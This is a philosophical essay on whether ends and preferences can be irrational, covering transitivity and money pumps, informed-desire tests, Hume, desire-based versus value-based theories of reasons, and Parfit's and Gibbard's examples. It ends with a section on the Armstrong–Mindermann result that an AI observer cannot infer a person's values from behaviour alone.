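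Maurice could still keep his dollar by resolving at the start to refuse every offer. At the third offer, he would then have to turn down mountaineering, which he prefers, because of that resolution. This is less odd if, as Bratman holds, plans are meant to stop us from reopening questions, but Gustafsson thinks the approach has problems once it is spelled out in detail.

Few people ever meet such a travel agent. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) cites research that often found no evidence that people are worse off for violating the axioms of decision theory. This doesn't refute Gustafsson, because he holds that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the situations she happens to face. He isn't predicting that Maurice will lose money.

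Transitivity also differs from completeness, the requirement that people be able to rank every pair of options. The treasurer may be unable to rank a clinic against a school. If she were indifferent between them, adding a thousand dollars to the school's budget would make her prefer the school, but the extra money may leave her as unsure as before. She might then exchange a clinic for a school, and the school for a slightly smaller clinic, without going against any preference. Gustafsson concedes that this is a poor way to exploit her, since she is equally free to keep the school, but he still argues that rationality requires completeness. That requirement is harder to accept than transitivity, because people with several serious ends often can't rank them.

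### What counts as the same outcome

Maurice can also defend himself by explaining his choices:

| Choice | What he picks | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home | Cities bore him |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Mountaineering frightens him |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering | Staying at home would be cowardly |

Staying at home is cowardly only if the alternative is mountaineering, because he thinks of choosing Rome over the mountains as cultured. If we treat staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice as different outcomes, Maurice is ranking four outcomes (≻ means "is preferred to"):

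home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home with cowardice

The cycle has gone, and Maurice seems fairly reasonable.

Broome objects that anyone could do the same. Even if Maurice makes the same three choices for no reason, he can distinguish "home when the alternative is Rome" from "home when the alternative is mountaineering" and rank them first and last. This works for any cycle, so transitivity by itself rules out no pattern of choices. It constrains choices only if we add a claim about which differences between outcomes it is rational to care about.

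Broome claims that two outcomes are different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice makes such a difference, but the mere fact that the alternative was Rome does not. A Humean can't accept this claim, because it implies that some preferences are irrational in themselves. In a passage quoted in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018), Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

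The money pump depends on a similar claim. Maurice could refuse to pay the dollar because he thinks paying to stay at home is worse when he could have stayed there for free. Gustafsson answers that it is irrational to care whether he could have stayed for free.

Moderate Humeans have tried to avoid Broome's conclusion. James Dreier asks whether Maurice really cares how his options are paired. Dreier would call Maurice irrational if Maurice hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed it but didn't care about the pairings. Mamou argues that decision theory takes for granted a description of the outcomes that includes everything relevant to the agent, and that a separate theory should determine which descriptions are legitimate.

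Filipović objects that if the agent decides what is relevant, almost any cycle of preferences will pass as consistent, and if someone else decides, rationality requires more than consistency. He also finds Broome's principle hard to apply. Suppose Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having refused to climb one. It is hard to say whether feeling silly counts, as cowardice does, without first deciding what Maurice may rationally care about. Filipović suggests that we stop redescribing outcomes and accept that rationality requires transitivity only in some domains.

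Dreier's reply leaves the test some use. Suppose the treasurer prefers building A to B, B to C, and C to A, and when a colleague points this out, she admits that she doesn't care which buildings are being compared. She has made a mistake by her own standards and can correct it. But if she insists that the pairings matter to her, her colleague has to argue about what is worth caring about, which the test was supposed to avoid.

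### Exposing desires to the facts

Many preferences are consistent but misinformed. In *Ethics out of Economics* (1999), Broome says he brushes his teeth thoroughly twice a day to keep them healthy, but his dentist has been hinting that this wears them out. If the dentist is right, the facts should change what Broome prefers, but only by correcting his view of how to keep his teeth healthy. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), wanted to use facts to test what people desire for its own sake as well.

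Brandt called his procedure cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. Nobody may use value-laden language, offer rewards, threaten punishment, rely on personal prestige or put her into a relaxed state, because Brandt wanted only facts and logic to influence her. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment, and irrational otherwise.

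Brandt identified four common sources of irrational desires: false beliefs, attitudes that a culture instils artificially, generalisation from untypical cases, and early deprivation. Suppose the embezzling treasurer grew up poor and has craved money ever since. She now has a good pension and modest tastes, and the charity's fund would change little in her life. If her craving would fade once she had pictured all this clearly and often enough, it is irrational by Brandt's test, and a critic could tell her so without claiming that theft is wrong.

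Her craving may not fade, however. Brandt accepted that a desire counts as rational if a person learned it so firmly in childhood that no facts could remove it. Sennett objects that this standard would count the desires of a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger as rational, along with those of an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his family, job and friends. He suggests calling desires irrational if information would weaken them, rational if it would create or strengthen them, and neither if it would leave them unchanged. A craving would then no longer count as rational just because it resists information, but a parent's love for a child may fall into the same category as the alcoholic's desire to drink.

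Exposure to facts can also destroy a desire that has nothing wrong with it. In Allan Gibbard's example, someone who vividly pictured what was going on inside his companions' digestive systems might lose the wish to eat with them, even though he had learned nothing that counts against eating with others. Brandt's test measures how information affects a desire, but information can change a desire without giving anyone a reason to change it.

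Followers of Hume can instead use information to identify a person's ends, without calling any of them irrational. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, proposes that something is dear to a person if she would be pleased on fully representing it to herself, with refinements to exclude cases where she is drugged, half asleep or in a terrible mood. If the treasurer would feel no pleasure on fully and clearly picturing herself with the money, then on this view the money was never dear to her. Fehige can thus keep much of what is attractive in Brandt's test, but only by building that test into the definition of an end.

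### Rawls's plans of life

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) applies a similar test to whole plans of life. A rational plan must first satisfy principles of choice, such as taking effective means and preferring a plan that would achieve all the aims of another plan and more. Several plans usually pass, and the rational one among them is the plan a person would choose with what Rawls calls deliberative rationality. Given all the relevant facts, she would carefully consider what it would be like to carry out each plan and which would best realise her more fundamental desires.

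Rawls recognises that real people have to stop deliberating when more thought is no longer worth the effort. He also allows them to examine where their desires came from. Someone may find, for instance, that she acquired an aversion from an atypical childhood experience.

The best-known case in Rawls's discussion is a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in places such as park squares and well-trimmed lawns. He is intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls would first look for another explanation, such as that he counts grass to avoid other people. But if the man really enjoys this and nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, Rawls accepts that a rational plan for him will centre on counting grass. Talia's case differs because counting grass gave her no great pleasure.

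Rawls doesn't expect to meet many people like this. According to what he calls the Aristotelian Principle, people generally enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more when the ability is more developed or more complex. Someone who plays both draughts and chess well will usually prefer chess. But this is a generalisation about human psychology, so it doesn't imply that someone who doesn't fit it is making a mistake.

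Critics treat the grass counter as a counterexample, since he seems to be wasting his life however much he knows. Rawls can reply that his account describes what is good for this man, given his nature, not what is admirable. The reply is fair, but it means the test can show only whether an end suits the person who has it, not whether the end would be worth having if she were different.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

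Brandt and Rawls both assume that a person could, in principle, have all the relevant facts clearly in view. David Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), argues that there is no single way to present them. The treasurer could learn about infant deaths in her district from a table, a photograph or a film about one family. These might convey the same fact yet move her to different degrees. Telling her to use the most vivid version doesn't help much, because a film of a bereaved mother and a film of patients waiting at an overcrowded hospital may be equally vivid and pull her towards different projects.

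Comparing whole lives is harder still. David Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that an informed judge would have to know firsthand what each possible life is like, and that no one could have all of this knowledge at once. Part of what it is like to live as an Amish person may be not knowing what the rest of society offers. If so, someone who had already experienced the rest of society couldn't also experience Amish life as the Amish do. The judge might live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But it is unclear why suddenly remembering dozens of incompatible lives would make her a good judge of any of them.

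Connie Rosati adds a worry about character in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). What a life is like depends on the temperament of the person living it, so a cautious person and a reckless one would experience the same career differently. To appreciate every life open to her, a woman would need traits that no one could have together. Even if she could become such a person, the change would be so great that she could reasonably ask why that person's preferences should decide what is good for *her*. Paul's would-be parent faces this problem on a small scale, since having a child would inform her but might also change what she cares about.

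These objections seem decisive against the idea that one ideal standpoint could settle what everyone should want, but much weaker against smaller corrections. If the treasurer is attached to the clinic because she believes the district has no doctor, and someone shows her that three doctors practise there, she can reconsider without knowing what it is like to be Amish.

### Endorsing one's own desires

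In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Robert Nozick admits that nobody has an adequate theory of which goals are rational. He proposes conditions on rational preference that go beyond consistency but don't specify what people should want. A rational person would prefer, other things being equal, to satisfy the conditions of consistency. She would also want what she needs in order to have and act on preferences at all, such as staying alive and keeping her ability to choose. She would not pursue a goal that she knew to be impossible. Her preferences would fit with her preferences *about* her preferences, and they would come from a process that tends to produce preferences meeting the other conditions.

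These conditions exclude more than transitivity does. Someone who wanted to lose the ability to make any further choices, with nothing to gain by it, would violate them even if she ranked everything consistently. But because the conditions apply only "other things being equal," they allow a person to give up her life for a cause. An embezzler could easily satisfy them all, because she too needs to be alive and able to choose.

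The psychologist Keith Stanovich develops the idea that people have preferences about their preferences. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), he contrasts thin theories of rationality, which take a person's beliefs and desires as given and evaluate only whether her actions serve them, with broad theories, which also evaluate the beliefs and desires. Under a thin theory, a smoker who wants cigarettes more than anything she gives up for them is not irrational to smoke. Stanovich asks whether she also wants to have that desire. If she would prefer not to want to smoke, that preference conflicts with her desire, and she is less rational in the broad sense than a smoker who is content with wanting to smoke.

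One test of an end builds on Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it. A smoker who wishes she didn't want to smoke has already criticized her own desire, so a critic can appeal to that criticism. The test also doesn't require her to know everything, which would be impossible, because she only has to reflect on the desires she has.

A conflict between a desire and a higher-order desire doesn't show which one should change, and Stanovich doesn't assume that the higher-order one is right. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn wants to protect Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and thinks badly of himself for wanting to. He could make his desires agree by turning Jim in, but he would do better to revise the opinions that made him ashamed. An embezzler who is disgusted by her own greed could resolve the conflict by giving up the money or by learning to admire greed.

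### Which ends pass

The tests work best on a person who would accept the criticism once she understood it. They can show a treasurer that her ranking of projects is circular, that she wants a clinic only because of an outdated report, or that she is chasing a reputation she wishes she didn't care about. In each case the standard comes from her own concerns and the facts.

Some errors persist because no available fact would correct them. Broome imagines a valley where a river is certain to flood one side or the other. Flood-control works would keep all the farmers modestly prosperous. Without the works, half will be ruined and the rest will grow rich. Each farmer optimistically thinks the river will probably flood the other side. The evidence doesn't settle which side will flood, so none of them is irrational or ill informed. They all oppose the works, although Broome sets up the case so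 that building them is better.

The tests also don't exclude an end for harming other people. Suppose the embezzler ranks her options consistently, knows what the theft will do to the district, has pictured it often and vividly, and is pleased to be the sort of person who wants money. She passes, and so would a perfectly coherent Caligula who aimed at other people's suffering. Rawls avoids endorsing such plans by limiting them with separate principles of justice, which the test of deliberative rationality doesn't supply.

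A treasurer with a better end may even do worse on Brandt's test. Suppose she wants to run a clinic because she imagines grateful patients, but would lose that desire if she thought hard about the complaints, the paperwork and the night calls. Her desire is then irrational by that test, while the embezzler's desire for the money is rational.

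## Whether an end can be irrational in itself

Hume would not have been surprised that the competent embezzler passes the tests of consistency and full information. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the ..." He said the same about choosing his total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, and about preferring what he admits is his lesser good to his greater. His examples cover cruelty, absurd generosity and imprudence.

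### Hume's argument

The reasoning behind the examples is short. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, reconstruct it, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Reason is the discovery of truth and falsehood.
2. Only something that represents the world can be true or false.
3. Passions, including desires, represent nothing. Hume calls them "original existences", not copies of anything else.
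4. So no passion can be contrary to reason.

Hume allows criticism of a desire only when it rests on a bad belief. In Hubin's example, someone wants to wear a garlic necklace because he believes in vampires. Many desires depend on no such belief. Hubin calls a desire basic if no other desire motivates it. A thirsty man's desire for water is normally basic, whereas his desire to turn on the tap is motivated by his desire for water. If Hume is right, nobody can rationally criticise a basic desire.

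The weak point is the first step. Hubin thinks Hume assumes that judging whether something is rational always means judging whether it is likely to be true. Derek Parfit objected that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. Hubin imagines Hume replying that an irrational action is one whose agent has irrational beliefs about its effects, so that only reasons for believing are needed. But suppose a gambler knows that each spin of a roulette wheel is independent of the last, and cares only about winning, yet bets as though a run of reds made black more likely. His fault lies in how he acts on his beliefs, which are themselves rational, so an action can be contrary to reason even though it represents nothing.

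Hume's argument also rules out more than most of his followers want. If no intention can be contrary to reason, then it isn't contrary to reason to intend useless means or to fail to intend necessary ones. Jean Hampton, Elijah Millgram and Korsgaard conclude that Hume was a sceptic about all practical reason, including reasoning about means, but Kieran Setiya disputes this reading. If the sceptical reading is correct, people who want to criticise bad planning but never bad ends can't rely on Hume's argument, because it rules out both criticisms. They also can't rely on it if the gambler's case shows that it fails.

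Hubin rejects the argument but thinks its conclusion is nearly right. His "Neo-Humean" can criticise a basic desire for its effects. Someone who wants to watch the late show every night may have reason to get rid of that desire if it stops her from doing things she cares about more. But while she has the desire, it counts in favour of watching. Leaving aside desires that are logically impossible to satisfy, Hubin holds that every basic desire gives its owner some reason to act on it, so none is "rationally impotent".

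### What it means to say that rationality is instrumental

People often sum up views like Hubin's with the slogan that all practical rationality is instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several claims they might mean by it.

| Claim | Desire-based theory | Value-based theories |
|---|---|---|
| The only way to be incoherent in practice is to fail to take the means to one's ends | Doesn't need it | Don't need it |
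| The only truths about reasons are principles that pass reasons from ends to means | Must reject it | Must reject it |
| Every reason for an action is that it helps to bring about something desired or valuable | Needs it | Some accept it |
| People deliberate only about means, because there is nothing to evaluate in their final ends | Needs it, more or less | Reject it |

The claim about coherence seems false, because a person is also incoherent if she refuses to intend what she believes she ought to intend, or if she intends two things that she believes she can't both do. And if reasons only passed from ends to means, there would be no reasons at all. If nothing gives the treasurer a reason to open a clinic, then the aim of opening one can't give her a reason to apply for a licence.

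A desire-based theorist must say that the only reason to do something is that it helps bring about something the agent desires. Some value-based theorists would similarly say that the only reason to do something is that it helps bring about something valuable. Others think a person can have a reason to honour something valuable without bringing anything about, for example by keeping a promise to a friend who has died.

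Desire-based and value-based theories disagree most sharply about deliberation. On a desire-based theory, a treasurer who wonders which final ends she has reason to pursue only has to find out what she wants, which is a psychological question. On a value-based theory, she has to work out what is worth wanting.

### Where reasons come from

Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, distinguishes two kinds of desire-based theory. On instrumental theories, a person has a reason to do something if and only if it might help to fulfil one of her present desires. On deliberative theories, she has a reason to do it if and only if she would be motivated to do it if she knew the relevant facts and went through some process of deliberation. On both theories, the embezzler who knows the facts and still wants the money has a reason to take it.

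Parfit rejects both kinds and holds that desires never provide reasons. He explains why wanting a coffee still looks like a good reason to get one. What people want is usually worth having to some degree, so the two sides agree that they have a reason to get it. Having the coffee may also give them pleasure, and going without may distract them. The pleasure and the distraction depend on the desire, but on Parfit's view they provide the reason and the desire does not.

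The theories also differ on what makes a reason strong. On most desire-based theories, a reason is as strong as the desire behind it, whereas on value-based theories its strength depends on how good it would be to fulfil the desire. But Parfit thinks the deepest disagreement is about reasons for having desires. A value-based theorist can say that the deaths of infants in the district give the treasurer a reason to want a clinic, as well as a reason to open one. A desire-based theorist can say that she has a reason to open it if she already wants to prevent those deaths. On this view, if she doesn't, and a clinic would serve nothing else she wants, the deaths give her no reason to do anything.

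### The case for stopping at means

Fehige defends a moderate version of the view that people can reason about means but not about ends. He compares two men. The first wants to get rid of his toothache and knows that only an aspirin will help and that taking one conflicts with nothing else he wants, yet he doesn't think it advisable to take one. Something is badly wrong with his thinking. The second correctly believes that taking an aspirin would fulfil no desire he has ever had or will have. If he asked why he should take one, we would struggle to answer.

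The case of the second man is weak evidence for Fehige's view, because a value-based theorist would normally say the same about him. Aspirin is useful for relieving pain, and we naturally imagine that he isn't in pain. To decide between the theories, we need a case in which someone will be in pain and doesn't care about it.

Fehige also appeals to tolerance. He argues that it would be presumptuous to propose a theory of rationality on which collecting stamps is rational but collecting coins is not. He extends this to people who want to count blades of grass or drink paint. Such a person should check whether she has other desires at stake, such as a desire to survive. If she doesn't, and she strongly wants to do it, he thinks it is rational for her to go ahead.

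Value-based theories can also allow a wide range of ends. Raz holds that the value of a thing gives everyone some reason to engage with it, but that there are more worthwhile things than anybody can pursue, and often no best one. Someone may read Thomas Hardy instead of Joseph Conrad, or watch Orson Welles's films instead of reading either, without making a mistake. Both sides can therefore approve of collecting stamps or coins, though they disagree about drinking paint.

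Fehige also gives a more ambitious argument, which starts from what it is for someone's life to go well. Sunshine is of no use to a person who cares nothing about it or its effects, so welfare must involve her getting something she is interested in. Suppose a writer struggles during her final illness to finish a book that she wants people to read after her death, and someone throws the typescript away as soon as she dies. Fehige thinks this harms her although she never finds out, so welfare can't consist only of pleasure. He concludes that welfare is the fulfilment of desires, with pleasure as one of the things people desire. Since it is irrational not to do what one believes is best for oneself, it is rational to do what one believes will best fulfil one's desires.

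Even if we accept all this, it shows only that people have reason to fulfil their desires. Other things might also give them reasons. The embezzler may have a reason to take the money because it would be good for her, and a stronger reason to leave it because the theft would harm the district.

Critics also accuse Fehige of bringing back reasoning about ends, since he counts as a desire only what would survive full representation. He replies with an example from Richardson's work on final ends, in which a politician plans to help homeless people to impress voters. As the politician dwells on their condition, the idea of using them disgusts him, and he comes to want to help whether or not he wins. Richardson says that the politician has adopted a new final end, while Fehige says that he has discovered what his ends were all along. Fehige asks in what sense anyone could have desired a thing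 if he would stop desiring it once he looked at it harder. One answer is that the politician planned to use homeless people and would have done so. Most people would therefore say that he wanted to, so Richardson's description seems more natural.

### The tortoise

James Dreier gives a different argument for treating means as special. It adapts a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, published in 1895, in which a tortoise accepts two premises about a triangle:

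- (A) If two lengths both match a third, they match each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle both match a certain third length.

The tortoise won't accept the conclusion, (Z), that the two sides match each other. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, (C): if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C but still won't accept Z. Achilles could add "if A, B and C are true, Z must be true", but the tortoise would accept that too and still not accept Z. Adding premises doesn't help because he refuses to draw conclusions from the ones he has.

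A treasurer might intend to open a clinic and believe that she must apply for a licence, yet refuse either to apply or to give up the clinic. Persuading her to adopt a further end, that of taking the means to her ends, would not help, because she would then have one more end and still not take the means to it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreier concludes that nobody could give reasons to a person who does not accept the norm for means. Telling her that an action would serve one of her ends would not give her a reason to do it. He infers that a person must accept this norm to be open to any reasons, and that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental.

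The regress supports the claim that people need to be able to reason from ends to means, but it doesn't follow that all their reasons come from their desires. A value-based theorist also needs people to take the means to their ends, because otherwise they could never act on their reasons to pursue valuable things. The original tortoise's case suggests the same reply. If the evidence shows that the sides are equal, he may have good reason to believe it, even though he won't draw the conclusion and nobody can make him.

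Other philosophers have used the same regress for different purposes. Peter Railton uses it to respond to someone who asks why she should be rational. He thinks she is already asking whether being rational would serve her ends, and that she can't treat her commitment to taking means as just another end she might drop. Korsgaard uses it against the view that there are independent facts about what we ought to do, since one could always ask why one ought to apply them. Defenders of such facts reply that anyone who asks this hasn't understood them, because a fact about what we ought to do is already a requirement to do it.

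### Whether a norm for means needs a norm for ends

Korsgaard, Hampton and Robert Nozick have all argued that a norm for means can't be the only norm of practical reason. Nozick accepted that every theory of rationality includes such a norm, but thought it wasn't enough because it can assess a goal only by how well that goal serves other goals.

Korsgaard argues that the norm for means doesn't make sense on its own. Suppose a person's end is whatever she is most inclined to pursue at the time. Then if the embezzler abandons her scheme halfway through because she can't be bothered, she hasn't failed to take the means to her end, because her end is now to stay at home. She has failed only if she was still in some way committed to getting the money when she gave up. Korsgaard thinks this commitment involves seeing the end as good and believing that there is a reason to pursue it.

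Hampton argues against a common reason for accepting only the norm for means, which is that it seems less mysterious and easier to fit into a scientific picture of the world than a norm that applies to everyone regardless of what they want. But the claim that someone who intends to study law ought to take the entrance exam is still a claim about what she ought to do. If the claim that she ought to help a drowning stranger doesn't fit into the scientific picture, it is hard to see how the claim about the exam could.

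Desire-based theorists can answer both arguments. They can distinguish what the embezzler wants most on the whole from what she feels like doing this evening, so she can still fail. They also don't rely on a norm for means alone. They claim that desiring something gives a person a reason to bring it about, which is already a claim, though an undemanding one, about which ends she has reason to pursue. Hampton's argument removes one motive for their theory but doesn't show that the theory is false, and a thorough sceptic could accept her comparison and reject both kinds of norm. Neither argument settles whether desire is the right source of reasons, which philosophers have mostly tested with examples.

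### Mud and radios

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. When people ask what for, he says he just wants it. Anscombe thinks we can't make sense of this until he tells us what is desirable about the mud, such as its smell.

Her requirement is modest. The man has to see something good in what he wants, but he need not be right. The embezzler can meet it by saying that money buys comfort, and a sadist can meet it by saying that he enjoys causing pain. If Anscombe is right, there are limits to what people can intelligibly want, but those limits exclude very few bad ends.

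In 1993, Warren Quinn described a man in a peculiar state that makes him turn on a radio whenever he sees that one is off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, or to avoid silence. This state doesn't seem to give him even a slight reason to turn on a radio. So if a desire is only a tendency to act, it is hard to see why it should give anyone a reason to do anything.

Fehige agrees with Quinn that a tendency to act is not in itself a reason to act. He compares it to a quivering gland that causes someone to act, which nobody would mistake for a reason. Since Fehige ties desire to pleasure, he would say that the radio man has no desire to turn on radios if the thought of a playing radio gives him no pleasure, and has a reason to turn them on if it delights him.

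A value-based theorist can agree that the delighted man has a reason, and can explain it by the fact that delight is worth having. Quinn's example therefore refutes a crude desire-based theory but not Fehige's. It also makes Fehige's theory harder to distinguish from a value-based one when getting what one wants is pleasant.

### Pain on Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains as most people do, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He knows the agony will be his, that it will be far worse than the mild pain, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. Parfit thinks the man's pattern of concern is plainly irrational, because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

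The obvious objection to this man is that agony hurts just as much on Tuesdays. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, examines a similar argument against a character, Proximus, who cares less about pains the further off they are and often puts off a pain although he knows this will make it worse. His critics say that a later pain hurts no less when it comes. Parfit finds this an excellent argument but adds that people who care only about themselves can't use it, because a pain doesn't hurt any less when someone else feels it. If the argument works against Proximus, it also works against the embezzler, who ignores the suffering of untreated patients because it isn't hers.

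If it is irrational to care about when a pain occurs, nearly everyone may be irrational. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, unable to remember whether he has had his operation. Either he had it yesterday and was in agony for ten hours, which a drug has made him forget, or he will have it later today and be in agony for one hour. Most people in his place would much prefer to have had the ten hours yesterday. If this preference isn't irrational, people can sometimes rationally care about when a pain occurs as well as how bad it is.

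Parfit can reply that it might well matter whether a pain is over, but the name of the day could not matter. That seems right, but it is a judgement about what is worth caring about, and desire-based theorists deny that going against such a judgement is enough to make a person irrational.

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies that the man seems obviously irrational only because we haven't imagined him in enough detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes the two ways Street fills in the story.

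In one version, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he doesn't mind what will happen on Tuesday, but when Tuesday comes he is horrified and tries to cancel the operation he has booked. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week, so his earlier self looks more like someone who doesn't mind hurting another person than someone with an irrational attitude to his own pain.

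In the other, he stays indifferent on Tuesday itself. He feels the pain but is calm about it, as a monk might be while walking on hot coals. He is strange, but if he doesn't suffer from pain on Tuesdays in the usual way, it makes sense for him to book his operations then.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that this calm man isn't the one Parfit had in mind. If he sat in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. His preference may therefore track how he will feel rather than what day it is. We can test this by offering him a choice between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday, during which he will believe it is Wednesday and feel no calm. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering,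 he looks as irrational as Parfit said.

This is a good reply to Street's second story, and it includes a man who will be in agony and doesn't care, which Fehige's aspirin example lacked. It doesn't refute Hubin or Fehige, who could say that the man who chooses Tuesday is merely very odd. But they would also have to say that he has no reason to avoid torture next Tuesday if the torture conflicts with nothing he wants, and many people will find that harder to believe than any premise in favour of a desire-based theory.

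### Caligula and the anorexic

Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, no conflicting desires and no regrets. On a desire-based theory, he seems to have no reason to stop torturing people, and critics take this to refute the theory.

Street accepts that Caligula may have no reason to stop torturing people. She thinks this sounds outrageous partly because people take it to mean that torture is morally acceptable for him. But not all reasons are moral reasons. His conduct can still be as wrong as anything could be, and the rest of us have every reason to stop him. An actual tyrant would also be easier to criticise, because he would probably want other things, such as loyalty or safety, that his cruelty put at risk.

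Street also uses such characters against value-based theories. Caligula and the man who counts grass are as coherent as we are, and as sure of their values. If what matters doesn't depend on what anyone cares about, she asks, why should we think that we are the lucky ones who have found it? Her opponents reply that this would be worrying only if every set of values were about equally likely to be correct, and they see no reason to assume that. The reply is fair, but it means they must rely on some of their own values to defend those values.

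Gibbard's other example is an ideally coherent anorexic, who would rather starve to death than have a plumper figure. She knows what starvation will do to her, and her choice doesn't conflict with any of her other aims or standards. She is a harder case for Street than Caligula is. Caligula has victims, so a desire-based theorist can call what he does wrong and point to other people's reasons for protecting them. The anorexic harms mainly herself. If we want to say that something is wrong with her choice, we probably mean that she has reason to eat, which a desire-based theorist can't say.

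Gibbard thinks we can call the anorexic irrational without appealing to independent facts about value. On his account, calling an action rational expresses the speaker's acceptance of norms that permit it. Wallace and Kiesewetter classify such views as expressivist, since on these views normative judgements express attitudes such as plans rather than describe facts. We accept norms that tell people in the anorexic's position to eat, so we can say that she is irrational to starve. But she can say just as coherently that she would be irrational to eat, and the account doesn't settle which of us is right.

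### Irrational, wrong and without reason

These disputes are easier to follow if we separate three criticisms of a person: that she is irrational, that she acts wrongly, and that she has no reason for what she does. The table applies them to the ideally coherent Caligula, who is coherent on every view.

| Question about Caligula | Desire-based theorist | Value-based theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Does he have a reason to stop? | No | Yes, a decisive one |
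| Is he irrational? | No | Yes, if the word covers ignoring reasons that he is in a position to see |
| Does he act wrongly? | Yes, if an act can be wrong when the agent has no reason to avoid it | Yes |
| Do other people have a reason to stop him? | Yes, if it would serve something they want | Yes, whatever they want |

The condition in the third row is controversial. Many philosophers think that calling an act wrong implies that the agent has a reason not to do it. Philippa Foot questioned this in 1972, pointing out that the rules of a club or of etiquette can apply to someone regardless of what he wants, without giving him any reason to obey. If morality works the same way, a desire-based theorist can call Caligula's torture wrong while denying that he has a reason to stop. Critics will object that this makes morality no more binding than etiquette.

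In the second row, a value-based theorist's answer depends on what the theorist means by "irrational", as it did for the embezzler. By Parfit's standard, Caligula is irrational to continue, because he knows the facts that give him reason to stop. Someone who follows Broome and uses "irrational" only for incoherence would not call him irrational, but would still advise him to stop.

The last row matters most for the embezzler. Street's reply about Caligula is reassuring because most people do care about his victims. But suppose a trustee discovers the theft and cares as little about the district as the embezzler does. He has no stake in the charity's reputation and would rather avoid the trouble of reporting her. A value-based theorist can tell him that the patients' need for a doctor is a reason to report her, but a desire-based theorist has to look for something else he wants. If there is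 nothing, the desire-based theorist must admit that he has no more reason to stop the theft than she has.

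## Telling a bad end from bad means by observing behaviour

A trustee has to find out whether the treasurer is stealing before he can decide whether to report her. Suppose he notices that the charity paid a building firm $1,400 for work worth $1,000. She might be honest and have paid the invoice without checking it, or she might secretly own the firm and have overpaid on purpose. The entry in the accounts would be the same either way, so it doesn't show whether she is pursuing a good end badly or a bad end well.

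The trustee can often settle the matter by watching her for longer, but only because he already assumes something about how people get from what they want to what they do.

### One act, opposite explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for a program that tries to learn what a person wants from what the person does. They divide the person into two parts. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number for how much she values it. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. (This lets any values go with any degree of skill, which some philosophers dispute.) If π, her policy, is what she would do in every situation, then

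p(R) = π

The observer knows the agent's policy π and has to recover her planner p and reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the easiest case, in which he knows π perfectly and could predict everything she does. Even then, for any behaviour and any values, some planner would produce that behaviour from those values. The proof is trivial, as they say, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π.

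Reversing both the planner p and the reward function R creates a more troubling case. The planner −p treats every reward function as its opposite, so applying it to −R gives the same behaviour as applying p to R. The table shows this for a treasurer who can pay a padded invoice or query it.

| | Perfect planner who wants the money out of the charity | Perfectly perverse planner who wants the money kept in |
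|---|---|---|
| Value she puts on paying | +1 | −1 |
| Value she puts on querying | −1 | +1 |
| How she chooses | Takes the option she values most | Takes the option she values least |
| What she does | Pays | Pays |

These two treasurers will also act alike in every other choice. To fail the charity every time, the perverse one has to work out what would serve it best and then avoid doing it, because a careless person would sometimes get things right.

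Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Multiplying all of someone's rewards by ten doesn't change what she does, but this is harmless because her ranking of options stays the same. Two reward functions may also recommend the same action in one environment and different actions in another, and an observer can tell them apart by watching her in both. But more observation doesn't help rule out the perverse planner. The mistake could also be serious. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever a helper does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour would make the helper's choice at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

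### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

The perverse treasurer isn't much more complicated than the embezzler, though most people would dismiss her as absurd and prefer a simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and reversing both the planner and the values adds only a couple of minus signs to the program.

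A preference for short explanations also favours some that explain nothing. One such explanation is that the treasurer wants nothing and simply behaves as she does. Another is that she plans perfectly and values each action because it is the one she takes. Both are barely longer than a description of her behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than such a description, because anyone who has the planner and the reward function can work out the behaviour.

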